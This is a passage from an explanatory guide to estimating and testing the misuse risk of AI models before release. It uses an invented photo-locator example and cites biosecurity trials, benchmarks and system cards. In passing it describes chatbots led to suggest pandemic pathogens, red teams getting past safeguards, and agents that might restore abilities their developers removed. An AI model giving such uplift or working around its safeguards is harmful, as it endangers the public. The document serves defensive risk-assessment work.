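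The table is also based on the assumption that the same 100 people would try with or without the model. If the model is free and easy to use, another 200 people might try who otherwise would not. The marginal risk would then be 300 × 0.30 − 100 × 0.10 = 80 people a year, four times the original estimate. The number of newcomers depends partly on how widely the developer releases the model.

Counting the people found also treats every success as equally harmful. If one in ten of them were then assaulted, the original estimate would mean two extra assaults a year. Finding someone who lives in a refuge could do more harm than finding someone who lives alone. The team should therefore record, next to the count, what happens after a success and to whom.

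### Finding evidence for each number

The number of attempts is easiest to estimate from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in the past. Police reports and calls to stalking helplines could give the photo team a lower limit, since many victims never report. The requests that GeoSpy received show that some people will use a photo locator this way, but not how many. The U.S. AI Safety Institute also recommends considering how many malicious people there may be, their motives, and whether they have the means to act.

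Past cases can show how often people succeed with existing tools. Developers can estimate success with the model from standard tests of its abilities, attempts by experts to misuse it, and uplift trials, which compare people working with and without the model. The estimate should allow for barriers that the model doesn't remove, such as a locked building or a shortage of materials, and for how well society can respond. Courts, hospitals and victims' organisations are likely to know most about the harm.

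When there are too few records to estimate from, developers have to ask experts. Murray and colleagues had each expert give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated again. To check whether reviewers were reading the figures critically, the researchers gave one of them twelve probabilities, including three they had falsified along with the supporting reasons. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, in a field with plenty of data.

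Full exercises of this kind take a lot of experts' time. For the ransomware scenario, each expert had to make 50 sets of estimates, and only nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached took part. A small team with a narrow tool could instead ask three or four people who work with victims for a range and their reasons for it. The team should keep the answers so it can compare them with what happens later, as the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends doing with past estimates for proxy models.

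### Working with ranges and ranks

When a team has only a range, using just the most likely value can badly understate the average. Suppose the photo team thinks there are most likely 100 attempts a year, but possibly as few as 20 or as many as 1,000. A common formula for the average, which Murray and colleagues also use, adds the lowest value, four times the most likely value and the highest value, then divides by six. Here it gives (20 + 400 + 1,000) ÷ 6, or about 237 attempts. At that average, the model would add about 47 people a year, compared with 20 at 100 attempts.

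When several inputs are uncertain, a computer can draw a random value for each from its range, multiply the values, and repeat this thousands of times. The results show how often the harm would exceed a given level. In the ransomware study, a few very high outcomes made the average higher than three-quarters of the results, so a typical outcome would have understated the expected harm.

When even a range would be falsely precise, the team can sort likelihood and harm into broad bands, each perhaps ten times the one below, or rank its profiles. A ranking might put the stalker above the burglar because the stalker depends more on the model and does more harm. But multiplying a misuse's likelihood rank by its harm rank does not measure its risk, because the gap between first and second place may be tiny or enormous.

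The team also doesn't need a precise number if every plausible one leads to the same decision. If it would refuse to give the public unrestricted access to a model that added only two people a year, it can stop arguing about whether the true figure is 20 or 200.

Estimates this rough should not be the only basis for deciding whether to release a model. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit, similarly recommended using risk estimates mainly to choose capability thresholds, the levels of ability that a model may not pass without adequate safeguards. Its reason, given in comments on the U.S. AI Safety Institute's first draft, was that developers can measure abilities more reliably than risk.

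### When the model's mistakes do the harm

A photo locator helps a stalker when it is right, but a tool that flags suspects can do harm whether its flags are right or wrong. Most of those flags may be wrong if what the tool is meant to detect is rare, as with the face matcher at the demonstration.

Suppose one person in 10,000 is committing a certain kind of fraud, and a government agency runs a fraud predictor on a million people. The predictor has a sensitivity of 99%, which means it flags 99% of the people committing fraud. Its specificity is also 99%, so it correctly clears 99% of the people who aren't. The predictor flags 99 of the 100 people committing fraud, but it also wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent people. Only about 1% of the 10,098 people it flags are committing fraud.

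A person flagged by this predictor is about 99% likely to be innocent. But the agency could truthfully call the predictor 99% accurate, and an official who hears that figure may conclude that a flagged person is 99% likely to be guilty.

Raising the sensitivity to 100% would hardly help, because it would catch only one more fraudster. Raising the specificity to 99.9% would cut the false flags to about 1,000, but only 9% of flags would be correct. The base rate makes the biggest difference. If investigators used the original predictor only on a group in which one person in ten was committing fraud, about 92% of its flags would be correct.

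The harm from a false flag depends on what the agency does next. If an official needs one working day to check each flag, checking all 10,098 would take about 46 officials a full year. An agency without those staff might stop people's benefits before checking and wait for them to complain. To use the expected-harm formula here, the developer can replace the number of attempts with the number of people screened, and the chance of success with the chance that a screened person is falsely accused. It should then subtract the false accusations that the agency's existing method would have produced.

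### Grading the evidence for malicious use

Two misuses can have the same estimated harm even if one estimate comes from a thought experiment and the other from police records. In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) offer a way to track this difference. PPOu stands for plausibility, performance and observed use. They designed the framework for malicious use of general-purpose systems, but its questions also work for a narrow tool like the photo model.

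| Grade | Question | Example for the photo model | Number it helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Can the model do this at all? | A team member locates one recent picture of a consenting friend's home | Whether the chance of success is above zero |
| Performed in tests | How well does it do this, compared with other tools? | Volunteers try to locate 200 pictures, half of them with the model | Chance of success with and without the model |
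| Observed in the world | Do people use it for this? | A refuge reports that a stalker used the model | Attempts, and harm per success |

A developer can quickly get evidence that a misuse is plausible, before anyone outside is at risk. A result on a closely related task can be enough. For example, once MegaSyn could design new harmless molecules, it was plausible that it could design toxic ones. But one success doesn't show that the model is useful for the misuse. Testers may fail at a misuse that is possible because they haven't found the right way to use the model. Goldstein and Sastry mention a study in which telling a language model to take a deep breath improved its performance. Employees who expect their company to release the model may also have a reason not to test it thoroughly.

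Performance tests can show whether a model works well enough to be worth misusing. In one field experiment that Goldstein and Sastry describe, researchers sent letters written by people and by a language model to 7,132 American state legislators. Legislators answered the machine-written letters only a few percent less often, which suggests that someone could use a model to fake public opinion. But ethics limit what such tests can cover. The photo team can't ethically test whether its model helps a real stalker find his victim, so it would have to test volunteers, who may be less determined and know less about the person in the picture.

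A performance test also needs to compare what people can do with the model and without it. In a 2023 exercise, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got chatbots to suggest four pathogens that might cause a pandemic and explain how to make them. Policymakers and journalists took notice, but the exercise had not tested whether the students could have done as well with Google. Goldstein and Sastry thought it was premature to draw any conclusion about risk from the exercise.

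Only observed use shows what people choose to do, which is often not what experts expected. In the 1980s, American government analysts feared that publishing the source code for encryption would help the Soviet Union break into American networks, but the problem that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide their activities. Observed use leaves out people who escape notice, who may be more skilled than those who are caught or have different aims. Collecting more reports can make the estimate worse if they all come from the same visible part of the problem. Evidence from observed use also arrives only after the first victims have been harmed.

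The grades measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the harm. A developer may therefore have to take a severe harm that is only plausible more seriously than a minor one that is well documented.

### The dispute over marginal risk

The Google comparison is the main reason for using marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues argue that researchers can't attribute a harm to open models without showing what people could already do, how society already defends itself, and how easily it could adapt. They examined seven studies of misuse and found that six left out part of this analysis. In a preliminary assessment in early 2024, they found that open models added little risk from automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers and defenders already had tools for that. They found considerable added risk from nonconsensual sexual images, because open models let people without special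 skills make realistic pictures of a particular person.

An assessment of marginal risk can show that models add risk, not only that they are safe, and its result depends on when it is done. Murray and colleagues estimated that the AI models of late 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine cyberattack scenarios they studied.

Comparing an AI system with the process it would replace also helps when nobody can measure the total risk. A hospital, for example, may never learn which of the patients it sent home should have stayed. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes this comparison for cases where the correct answers are missing, late or too expensive to collect.

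Critics object mainly to the choice of baseline. If general chatbots improve until 25% of the people in the photo example succeed without the team's model, the model adds only 100 × (0.30 − 0.25) = 5 successes a year, although it hasn't changed and its users still find 30 people. A similar problem arises if four developers release photo locators in turn and each model raises the success rate by five percentage points, taking it from 10% to 30% overall. Together the four models add 20 successes a year, but each developer can truthfully say that its own model added only five.

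*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparing a model with the technology of about 2023 from comparing it with the riskiest models already available. Its review of policies found that developers were inconsistent about which comparison they meant. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that total risk could rise unnoticed when developers keep moving the baseline. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), this danger is greatest with open weights, because nobody can withdraw an earlier release that developers cite to justify later ones.

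*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks considered risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's policy at the time allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival.

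The reasoning behind such policies is that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if criminals can use another. Williams and colleagues reply that this holds only if criminals know about the other model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. These conditions may well not hold for photo locators. A stalker may not know about an obscure tool, even if it works as well as a well-known one, and two tools with different strengths may find more people together than either would alone. Williams and colleagues also draw an analogy to airlines, doubting that a regulator would let one cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

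The harshest criticism comes from *marginal risk is bs*, an undated post on the forum LessWrong. It argues that "everyone else is doing it" is a poor excuse for endangering other people's lives, and that a developer can make any increase in risk look small by taking smaller steps. A reader gave an example with three developers, each with an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. The first such AI decides the outcome, and it has a 10% chance of being safe. The total chance of disaster is about 89%, but the third developer adds less than three percentage points.

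Marginal risk is the right measure of what one model changes. Without it, the photo team might spend months preventing something that any search engine already allows. But a small marginal risk doesn't make the total risk acceptable. The team should report the increase over a fixed starting point, the increase over today's tools, and the total number of people found. In the chatbot example, these figures would be 20, 5 and 30. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) supports comparing models with existing tools, but finds that most evaluations still don't do so systematically.

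### Rare disasters and the margin of safety

Estimates of expected harm can vary widely for a disaster that has never happened. Suppose a misuse would kill a million people. If its chance is one in a million each year, the expected harm is one death a year, but if the chance is one in 10,000, it is 100 deaths a year. Experts may have no evidence for choosing between these two probabilities.

The absence of past attacks is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a kind of attack has not happened in 30 years, statisticians still can't rule out, with 95% confidence, a yearly chance of almost 10%. That calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same, and a powerful new model might change them. Aviation can set much stricter limits. Murray and colleagues note that the American regulator requires failures that would prevent safe flight to happen less than once in a billion flight hours.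 Aircraft makers can use long records of how parts fail to support claims that they meet this limit, but AI developers have no comparable record of misuse.

If the possible harm includes the end of humanity, the calculation may not work at all. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that the harm then seems infinite, so even a negligible chance of it outweighs everything else. It suggests borrowing the principle from British safety regulation that risks should be made "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, a developer keeps adding precautions until the burden of the next one would far outweigh the safety it adds. The developer still has to judge what is reasonable, but can compare precautions without knowing the exact chance of disaster.

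Developers can also add a margin of safety, since the real risk may exceed the measured risk. Goldstein and Sastry suggest treating a misuse as plausible if the model fails at it but comes close enough that further training could make it succeed. Similarly, when Anthropic released its language model Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter protections although it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the threshold for them. Another developer, xAI, refers to "a margin of security" in its framework when deciding which risks are acceptable, according to *Silent Revision* (2026).

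The photo team measured a 30% success rate, but a stalker who knows his victim might do better than the team's testers. If the team plans for 45%, its estimate rises from 20 people a year to 100 × (0.45 − 0.10) = 35. But an inflated estimate may lead the team to turn away archivists who would have done no harm. Margins also compound. If, to be safe, a developer doubles the attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success, its estimate becomes eight times as large. The team should therefore write its best estimate first, then add the margin once and explain its size.

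## Testing whether the model has the dangerous capability

The photo team's estimates depend heavily on how often a stalker would succeed with the model, which the team can learn only by testing. Practice 4.1 of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft recommends starting with inexpensive tests, which may be enough to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If the results are unclear or suggest a risk, the developer should run slower, more precise tests. It should test during training, after training, and again when the model is part of a finished product.

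A model's failure on a test is reassuring only if the test was easier than the real misuse and the testers did everything they could to help the model succeed. If the model succeeds, that is worrying only when the task resembles something a misuser would need to do.

| Test | What it requires | If the model seems unable | If the model seems able |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published evidence | An expert's reading time | Weak reassurance, since perhaps nobody looked | Reason to test this model directly |
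| Scoring rubric | Agreed criteria and people to apply them | Other tools deserve attention first | Experts should examine the tool closely |
| Benchmark | A set of tasks and some computing | Good reassurance, if the tasks were easy and the model did its best | The model can do the task, but people may not be able to use its answers |
| Red team | Weeks of skilled people's time | Reassurance about attackers no better equipped than the team | Someone with that skill and access could do it |
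| Controlled trial | Many volunteers, sometimes for months | Any uplift is probably smaller than the trial could detect | A measured uplift for people like the volunteers |

### Reading published evidence

Other people may already have tested a similar model. PIGEON placed about 40% of street panoramas within 25 kilometres of their true location, so the photo team can assume from the start that its own model may recognise regions. But the team most needs to know whether such a model could lead a stalker to a particular street. It can't learn that from this result, because a circle with a 25-kilometre radius covers nearly 2,000 square kilometres.

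Published evidence also covers only what researchers chose to study. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed research on whether language models, or programs that predict or design things such as proteins and genes, could increase the risk of biological harm. It concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk, but that the existing studies were at an early stage, often speculative, or limited in their methods. This evidence offered little reassurance even then, and models have improved greatly since.

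For biological tools, reading may still be the best first test, because trying the tool out can be dangerous, as Halstead explains in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, an undated post for the Centre for the Governance of AI. People who test a chatbot mostly check whether it can give a beginner information that experts already have, so a successful test adds nothing to what the world knows. A biological tool might instead produce a new design for a dangerous virus, in which case the testers would have created the hazard they were looking for. To find out whether the design worked, they would also have to make and study the virus, which would be expensive and very risky.

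The MegaSyn experiment raised the same problem in chemistry. It left the company with a list of dangerous candidate molecules, and the researchers could not safely check how many would work.

Halstead suggests that governments list the dangerous capabilities a biological tool could have, judge how much risk each would create, and search published papers for signs that existing tools have these capabilities. This requires no new experiments. Governments should keep the results private, since even a review of published work can draw attention to its most dangerous parts.

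The method has a gap when a developer's tool is new, because nobody has published anything about the tool. But the developer usually has its own test results, which may reveal more than it realises. If a tool predicts which mutations let a virus escape immunity, the same accuracy that makes it useful to vaccine designers would make it useful to an attacker. The developer can measure that accuracy against public results, without using the tool to predict anything new.

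Most other narrow tools are much safer to test, because a correct answer doesn't create a new weapon. A team can try a face matcher on volunteers, a hospital risk score on old records, and a photo locator on photos of consenting friends' homes. The team still has to protect people's privacy.

### Scoring many tools with one rubric

A rubric lets assessors score different tools by the same criteria. In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and the research institute RAND Europe published a Global Risk Index for AI-enabled biological tools. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes how the researchers made it. They defined eight categories, such as protein engineering and the prediction of how a pathogen behaves, and found 1,131 tools from 76 countries. They then chose 57 of the most advanced for full assessment and gave each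 a single score based on its capabilities relevant to misuse, its maturity, and how easily people could get it.

The researchers rated 13 of the 57 tools "Red", meaning they recommended action. They rated another 15 "Amber", meaning the tools need case-by-case follow-up, and saw no need for immediate action on the other 29. Eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) were fully open source.

The share of tools rated Red is probably lower than 23% among all 1,131 biological tools, because the researchers deliberately chose advanced ones to score. According to Zakaria, the scoring is meant to help decide which tools to assess in more depth. A Red rating doesn't show that anyone could make a weapon with the tool.

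A combined score suits that purpose, since a powerful tool that anyone can download is more urgent than one that nobody outside its laboratory can use. It is less suitable for deciding whether to release a tool. An unreleased tool may get a low score partly because it is unavailable, so using that score to justify releasing it would be circular.

RAND's 2026 risk-scoring tool avoids this problem by rating two things separately. According to ThinkTankWeekly, a site that summarises policy research, one scale measures how severe a biological modification could be, and the other measures how much technical skill making it requires. The tool covers five functions of viruses, including which hosts they can infect and how they spread. It also considers how much AI helps less skilled people, since a severe modification is a greater concern when more people have the skill to make it. RAND concluded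 that technical barriers will keep falling as AI tools become more accessible, and proposed using the scores to set regulatory limits and conditions for federal funding.

An index like this goes out of date quickly. Most of the 57 tools in the Global Risk Index had appeared within the 18 months before the research. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a planned replacement for one-off assessments. A language model would read descriptions of new tools and help sort them, and experts would review the ones that seemed most important. The public would see summaries, and trusted governments would get the details. RAND is still developing the observatory, so it does not yet provide ratings for developers to use.

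The observatory will also include a calculator that estimates a model's risk from the characteristics and release plans that developers enter. RAND does not intend the estimate as a safety certificate, which is sensible because the people entering the information may want to release the model.

### Running a benchmark

A benchmark gives a model a fixed set of tasks and marks the answers, usually automatically. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading language models on three biology tasks. Each model worked as an agent, which means it could use software and carry out a series of steps by itself. The tasks were to design DNA fragments that fit together, write instructions for a laboratory robot, and solve a dual-use design problem with no published solution.

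For comparison, the researchers hired biologists with a doctorate or similar experience and gave them up to five hours for each task. The experts' average scores were 33% for the DNA fragments, 20% for the robot and 22% for the dual-use problem. Every model that attempted a task did better than the median expert. The models did best on tasks with well-documented methods and worst on the dual-use problem. To check whether results on the robot task carried over to physical lab work, the researchers had an older model, o4-mini-high, write instructions for a real robot. A person passed error messages back to the model until the instructions ran, and the robot assembled the DNA correctly in all three attempts.

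The comparison with experts may make the models look slightly better than they are, because each expert was paid $200 for finishing a task regardless of the answer's quality and so had limited reason to keep improving it. But without any human scores, readers could not judge whether a model's score of, say, 60% was impressive.

Refusals can also distort a benchmark. Three of the models refused every attempt at the dual-use task. Their safeguards worked on those requests, but the results don't show whether the models could have solved the task. Developers should therefore test a model with and without its safeguards, particularly if they are considering releasing its weights openly.

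#### Getting the model to do its best

The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends that testers maximise a model's performance by rewording requests, adding software around the model or fine-tuning it. If a misuser could put in more effort than the testers, the developer should allow for that when interpreting the results. The photo team, for example, could fine-tune its model on pictures of a single city and measure its accuracy there again. If accuracy rises sharply, the original score understated what someone with the weights could do.

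The Institute also recommends avoiding overlap between training data and test data, and measuring any that remains. If the photo team takes its test pictures from the same website as its training pictures, the model may have been trained on some of them. Its score would then overstate how well it locates new pictures. The team can prevent this by asking volunteers to take new pictures for the test.

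The test should still include some streets that appear in the training data. A stalker's victim may well live on one of them, though the picture she has just posted is probably not in the data. Leaving those streets out would make the model look safer than it is.

A high benchmark score doesn't show that someone could use the model to carry out every step of the misuse. The Institute warns that cheap tests may suggest a dangerous ability that more realistic tests don't confirm. It therefore recommends comparing test scores with what people have done with proxy models.

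### Designing a red team

A red team is a group that acts as an adversary and tries to misuse a model. Practice 4.2 of the Institute's draft covers testing whether a red team can get past a model's safeguards, but most of its advice applies equally to testing what a model can do.

The red team needs a clear goal, a measure of success and a reason to try hard. The photo team could ask its red team to find the streets where 20 consenting volunteers live, using pictures the volunteers have taken, and pay a bonus for each correct answer. This is easier than the real misuse, because a stalker would also have to get the pictures and confirm the address. The Institute recommends making a substitute task at least as easy as the harm it represents. If the red team fails, a stalker with similar resources would probably fail too.

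The hardest part is matching the adversary's resources. The stalker in the team's profile has years of personal knowledge about the victim and more than six months to work, while a red team might have two weeks and know nothing about the volunteers. To make up for this, the photo team could have each volunteer's friends supply the kind of facts a former partner would know. The Institute suggests other ways to compensate, such as giving the red team more access to the model or dividing a complex task into parts.

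The developer should choose red team members for their ability to do the task and their independence, which usually means people from outside the company. They may need a written promise that the developer won't take legal action against them for breaking its terms of service. The red team should know at least as much about the model and its safeguards as a real attacker could find out.

The Institute also recommends testing each level of access a misuser might have, from a limited API to the weights, and finding the lowest level at which the red team succeeds. If the photo team's testers fail with ten requests a day but succeed with unlimited requests, the team can use that result when choosing a release level.

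A report that the red team found nothing means very little unless readers also know who was on the team, how long they had and what access they were given. Two students working for a weekend could report the same result as professional investigators working for three months.

### Trials with people

Experts may succeed with a model because they already know a great deal. To find out whether a model helps beginners, researchers can give it to a randomly chosen group of beginners and compare their results with those of beginners who don't have it.

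Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. One group could use the internet but not language models. The other could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the volunteers worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a virus that is not known to cause disease, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group each result came from.

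Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 people without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. On the easiest core task, growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with the models and 55.3% without them, a difference that was close to significant. The volunteers with models also got further through the work. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more of them completed the step than volunteers without models.

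After the trial, the researchers combined results across tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that the models made success less likely.

The trial could easily have missed an important effect on the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them, but the work was much harder than they expected. If the models had roughly doubled the low success rate they observed, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the difference. By the usual formula, a trial needs more than 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a very large uplift than against a moderate one.

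#### What the trial implies about stronger models

Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that leading models could do. The models in the trial are now well over a year old, and newer ones have probably improved on at least one of their weaknesses. The trial's models often gave volunteers the wrong DNA sequences and materials for one of the core tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 later got a perfect score in every run of ABC-Bench's DNA fragment design task, which requires some of the same skills.

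Better answers may not remove the other obstacles. Volunteers in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. Volunteers who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells. Those with models became less confident over time that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that the models would have helped. This is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask people how useful a model would be for a task they have not tried with it.

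About 94% of the volunteers failed to complete the core tasks, even though the researchers provided an equipped laboratory and the materials. A real attacker would have to obtain both and then connect all the steps. Higher test scores for a model don't remove these barriers, although laboratory robots and remote laboratories may lower some of them. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question.

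#### A smaller trial for a narrow tool

A narrow tool often needs a much simpler trial. Suppose the photo team gives 200 pictures to 200 volunteers, one each, and lets half of them use the model. In this invented example, 50 of the 100 people with the model work out where their picture was taken, compared with 17 of the 100 without it. The difference is 33 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 21 to 45 points.

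This trial measures only one of the steps a stalker must complete. In the team's earlier estimate, 80% of stalkers could obtain a picture, and 75% of those who found the place could confirm the address. With 100 attempts a year, the model would help stalkers find about 20 more people (100 × 0.80 × 0.33 × 0.75). Replacing 0.33 with the two ends of the range gives roughly 12 and 27.

### Testing tools together with agents

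Testing a tool alone can miss what an agent could do with it. Many biological tools are hard for beginners to use, because they have to choose the right one, prepare its inputs, write programs and interpret technical results. When GPT-4 and Claude 3 were current, Halstead thought general-purpose AI might eventually do this work for beginners but was not yet good enough.

That barrier is now weaker. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an association of AI companies, cites a RAND study in which agents could already do the first steps of choosing and operating several biological tools. The brief warns that agents could let more people use existing capabilities and could help experts combine tools to do things that would otherwise be impractical. It recommends testing agents and biological tools together, because the combination may have abilities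 that separate tests don't reveal.

The Frontier Model Forum also wants developers to test whether agents can rebuild a restricted tool from published papers, or restore abilities that its developer removed. If agents can do either, withholding the tool provides less protection than its developer thinks. The brief draws on conversations with experts and does not measure the size of these risks, but its argument applies to any tool protected mainly by being hard to use.

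Testing every tool with every agent would be impractical. Ten tools and five agents make 50 pairs, and new agents appear every few months. A rubric can identify the few tools that most need testing with an agent. Someone also has to repeat the tests as agents improve, even if the tool stays the same. Once a tool's weights are public, its developers can't withdraw it if a later test reveals a danger.

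An agent that collects pictures of homes on its own could also make the photo team's burglar scenario more realistic. The team can test this safely by giving an agent invented accounts containing volunteers' pictures and counting how many homes it locates without help.

### Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold

Developers of leading language models often compare test results with capability thresholds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 sets out two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower, CB-1, covers help with known weapons, and the higher, CB-2, help with novel ones.

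In November 2026 Anthropic judged that its next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed CB-2. Mythos is the same underlying model as the generally available Fable, which has stronger biology safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Results from Mythos are therefore better evidence of what the model itself can do.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of one exercise behind the judgement. Thirty-two participants used the model in two research scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare earths, and 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no report from any of these exercises has so far scored more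 than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

These measures could support different decisions. The estimated time saved nearly doubled between the two models, while feasibility remained low. The results might have been close to a threshold based on time saved, but would not have been close to one based on feasibility. The time figures are also estimates by graders and participants, which are weaker evidence than a comparison with similar teams working without the model.

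Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews the safety documents of most major models, agreed with Anthropic's decision but complained that it was unclear what result would have led to a different one. He expects someone will eventually find a way around the weaknesses of these models, and their abilities will then jump. "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance," he wrote.

His doubt is reasonable, because such a jump might not require a new model. If users found a better way to work with an existing one, its abilities could change after the developer had finished testing. Developers can prepare for this by retesting older models when new methods appear. They can also give testers help with whatever the model does badly. In Anthropic's exercise, for example, an expert could have discarded the model's weaker ideas at each stage. If that had raised feasibility from 3 to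 8, it would have shown that poor judgement was the main remaining barrier, and that anyone with better judgement might get past it.

Developers can answer Mowshowitz's complaint more easily, by writing down before a test what result would change their decision. The photo team might decide not to give the public unrestricted access if volunteers with the model locate at least 15 more pictures per 100 than volunteers without it. In the invented trial, the difference was 33, and even the low end of the range was 21.

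## Choosing how widely to release the model

The photo team now estimates that its model would help stalkers find about 20 more people a year, and its trial supports that figure. The team also has to decide how much harm is too much, and weigh the harm each release level would prevent against that level's drawbacks. The most detailed guide to choosing a release level for narrow tools comes from biology.

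### Matching access to risk

Carter and Butchello sort biological AI tools into four risk levels, according to how much a tool could help someone make a pathogen or toxin more harmful. For each level, they recommend who should get the full model (its code, data and weights) and who should be able to use it through an API.

| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
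|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Works across many forms of life, but nobody has checked its output in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs versions of a common gene-therapy virus that escape existing immunity, but probably can't do this for other viruses | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
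| 4, high | Models high-risk pathogens, and its developer checked it against new laboratory data on how variants behave | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

From level 2 upwards, hosted use of a tool follows the rule for downloading a tool one level lower. The rule is looser for hosting because the host can watch how people use the tool and keep its safeguards in place. Even counting each user's requests can reveal something unusual, and the host can then check that user more closely. Some experts Carter and Butchello interviewed added that hosting, with basic checks on users, makes it harder for AI agents to use a tool unnoticed.

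Three factors can raise a tool's level:

- **New experimental data.** Data on pathogens are scarce, so a tool that learned from measurements nobody else has may be able to do things that other tools can't.
- **Novel designs.** A tool is more worrying if it can design working molecules very unlike those in nature, especially if laboratory tests have confirmed that they work.
- **Generality.** A tool that works on many organisms gives an attacker more to choose from.

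No single factor determines the level. The level 2 example is extremely general, but its output is untested. The level 3 example works on only one virus, but escaping immunity is much closer to what an attacker would want.

Carter and Butchello offer the levels as a starting point for developers who lack the resources for a full assessment with biosecurity experts, and they expect few tools to reach levels 3 and 4. But developers choose the level themselves, and they have a reason to choose a low one because the higher levels require staff to check applicants. The table also has no level for withholding a tool from all outsiders. Even at level 4, someone with a suitable project may download the tool, and the developer can't take it back if that person is dishonest or careless. Carter and Butchello mention an optional precaution, which is to let users work with the weights on protected computers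 that don't allow copying. This ought to be required for the most dangerous tools.

Two of the three factors also apply to a photo locator. If the team trained its model on unpublished pictures with recorded addresses, the model might recognise places that other locators don't. A model that can locate any photograph is also riskier than one that works only on street scenes from before 1960.

### Delaying, narrowing or changing a release

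The U.S. AI Safety Institute doesn't use fixed levels. Practice 5.2 of its draft asks the developer to list the ways it might release the model and estimate the residual risk of each, the risk that remains with safeguards in place. Under Practice 5.3, the developer should delay or change a release if its residual risk is too high. The developer could add safeguards, take more time to estimate the risk, or release the model to fewer people.

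Whether to wait for better data or change the release depends on whether the data could affect the decision. If the photo team thought its model might add anywhere from 1 to 200 people a year, it could reasonably wait for better data from stalking helplines. But its trial gave a range of about 12 to 27, and the team considers even 12 too many, so it has to change the release whatever further measurement would show within that range.

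The Institute also favours low-risk releases that provide evidence about real use, such as a hosted trial with a few archives. It recommends a larger margin of safety when the possible harm is more severe or less certain, because people keep finding new ways to misuse a model after its release. The margin has to cover new misuses of a hosted model only until the developer notices and responds, but for open weights it has to cover them for as long as copies exist.

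Practice 5.3 doesn't define how much risk is too high, so the developer has to set its own tolerance and record why it believes the release falls within it. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025) recommends also recording the options the developer considered and its reasons for choosing among them. New staff can then look up why the team doesn't publish the weights.

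### Comparing the photo team's options

The photo team considers open weights, a public website with filters meant to block harmful requests, and a website for vetted users only. The figures in this comparison are invented.

| Release | Extra people found a year | Total found a year | Prints labelled a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 20 | 30 | 100,000 |
| Public website with filters | 5 | 15 | 90,000 |
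| Vetted users only | 0.4 | 10.4 | 60,000 |
| No release | 0 | 10 | 0 |

With open weights, the model helps in all 100 attempts a year and raises the chance of success from 10% to 30%, which adds 20 people a year. The website's filters block use of the model in three out of four attempts. The blocked stalkers still have search engines and succeed 10% of the time, so the model helps in only 25 attempts and adds 25 × 0.20 = 5 people a year. Vetting reduces the increase to 0.4 people a year, or two every five years.

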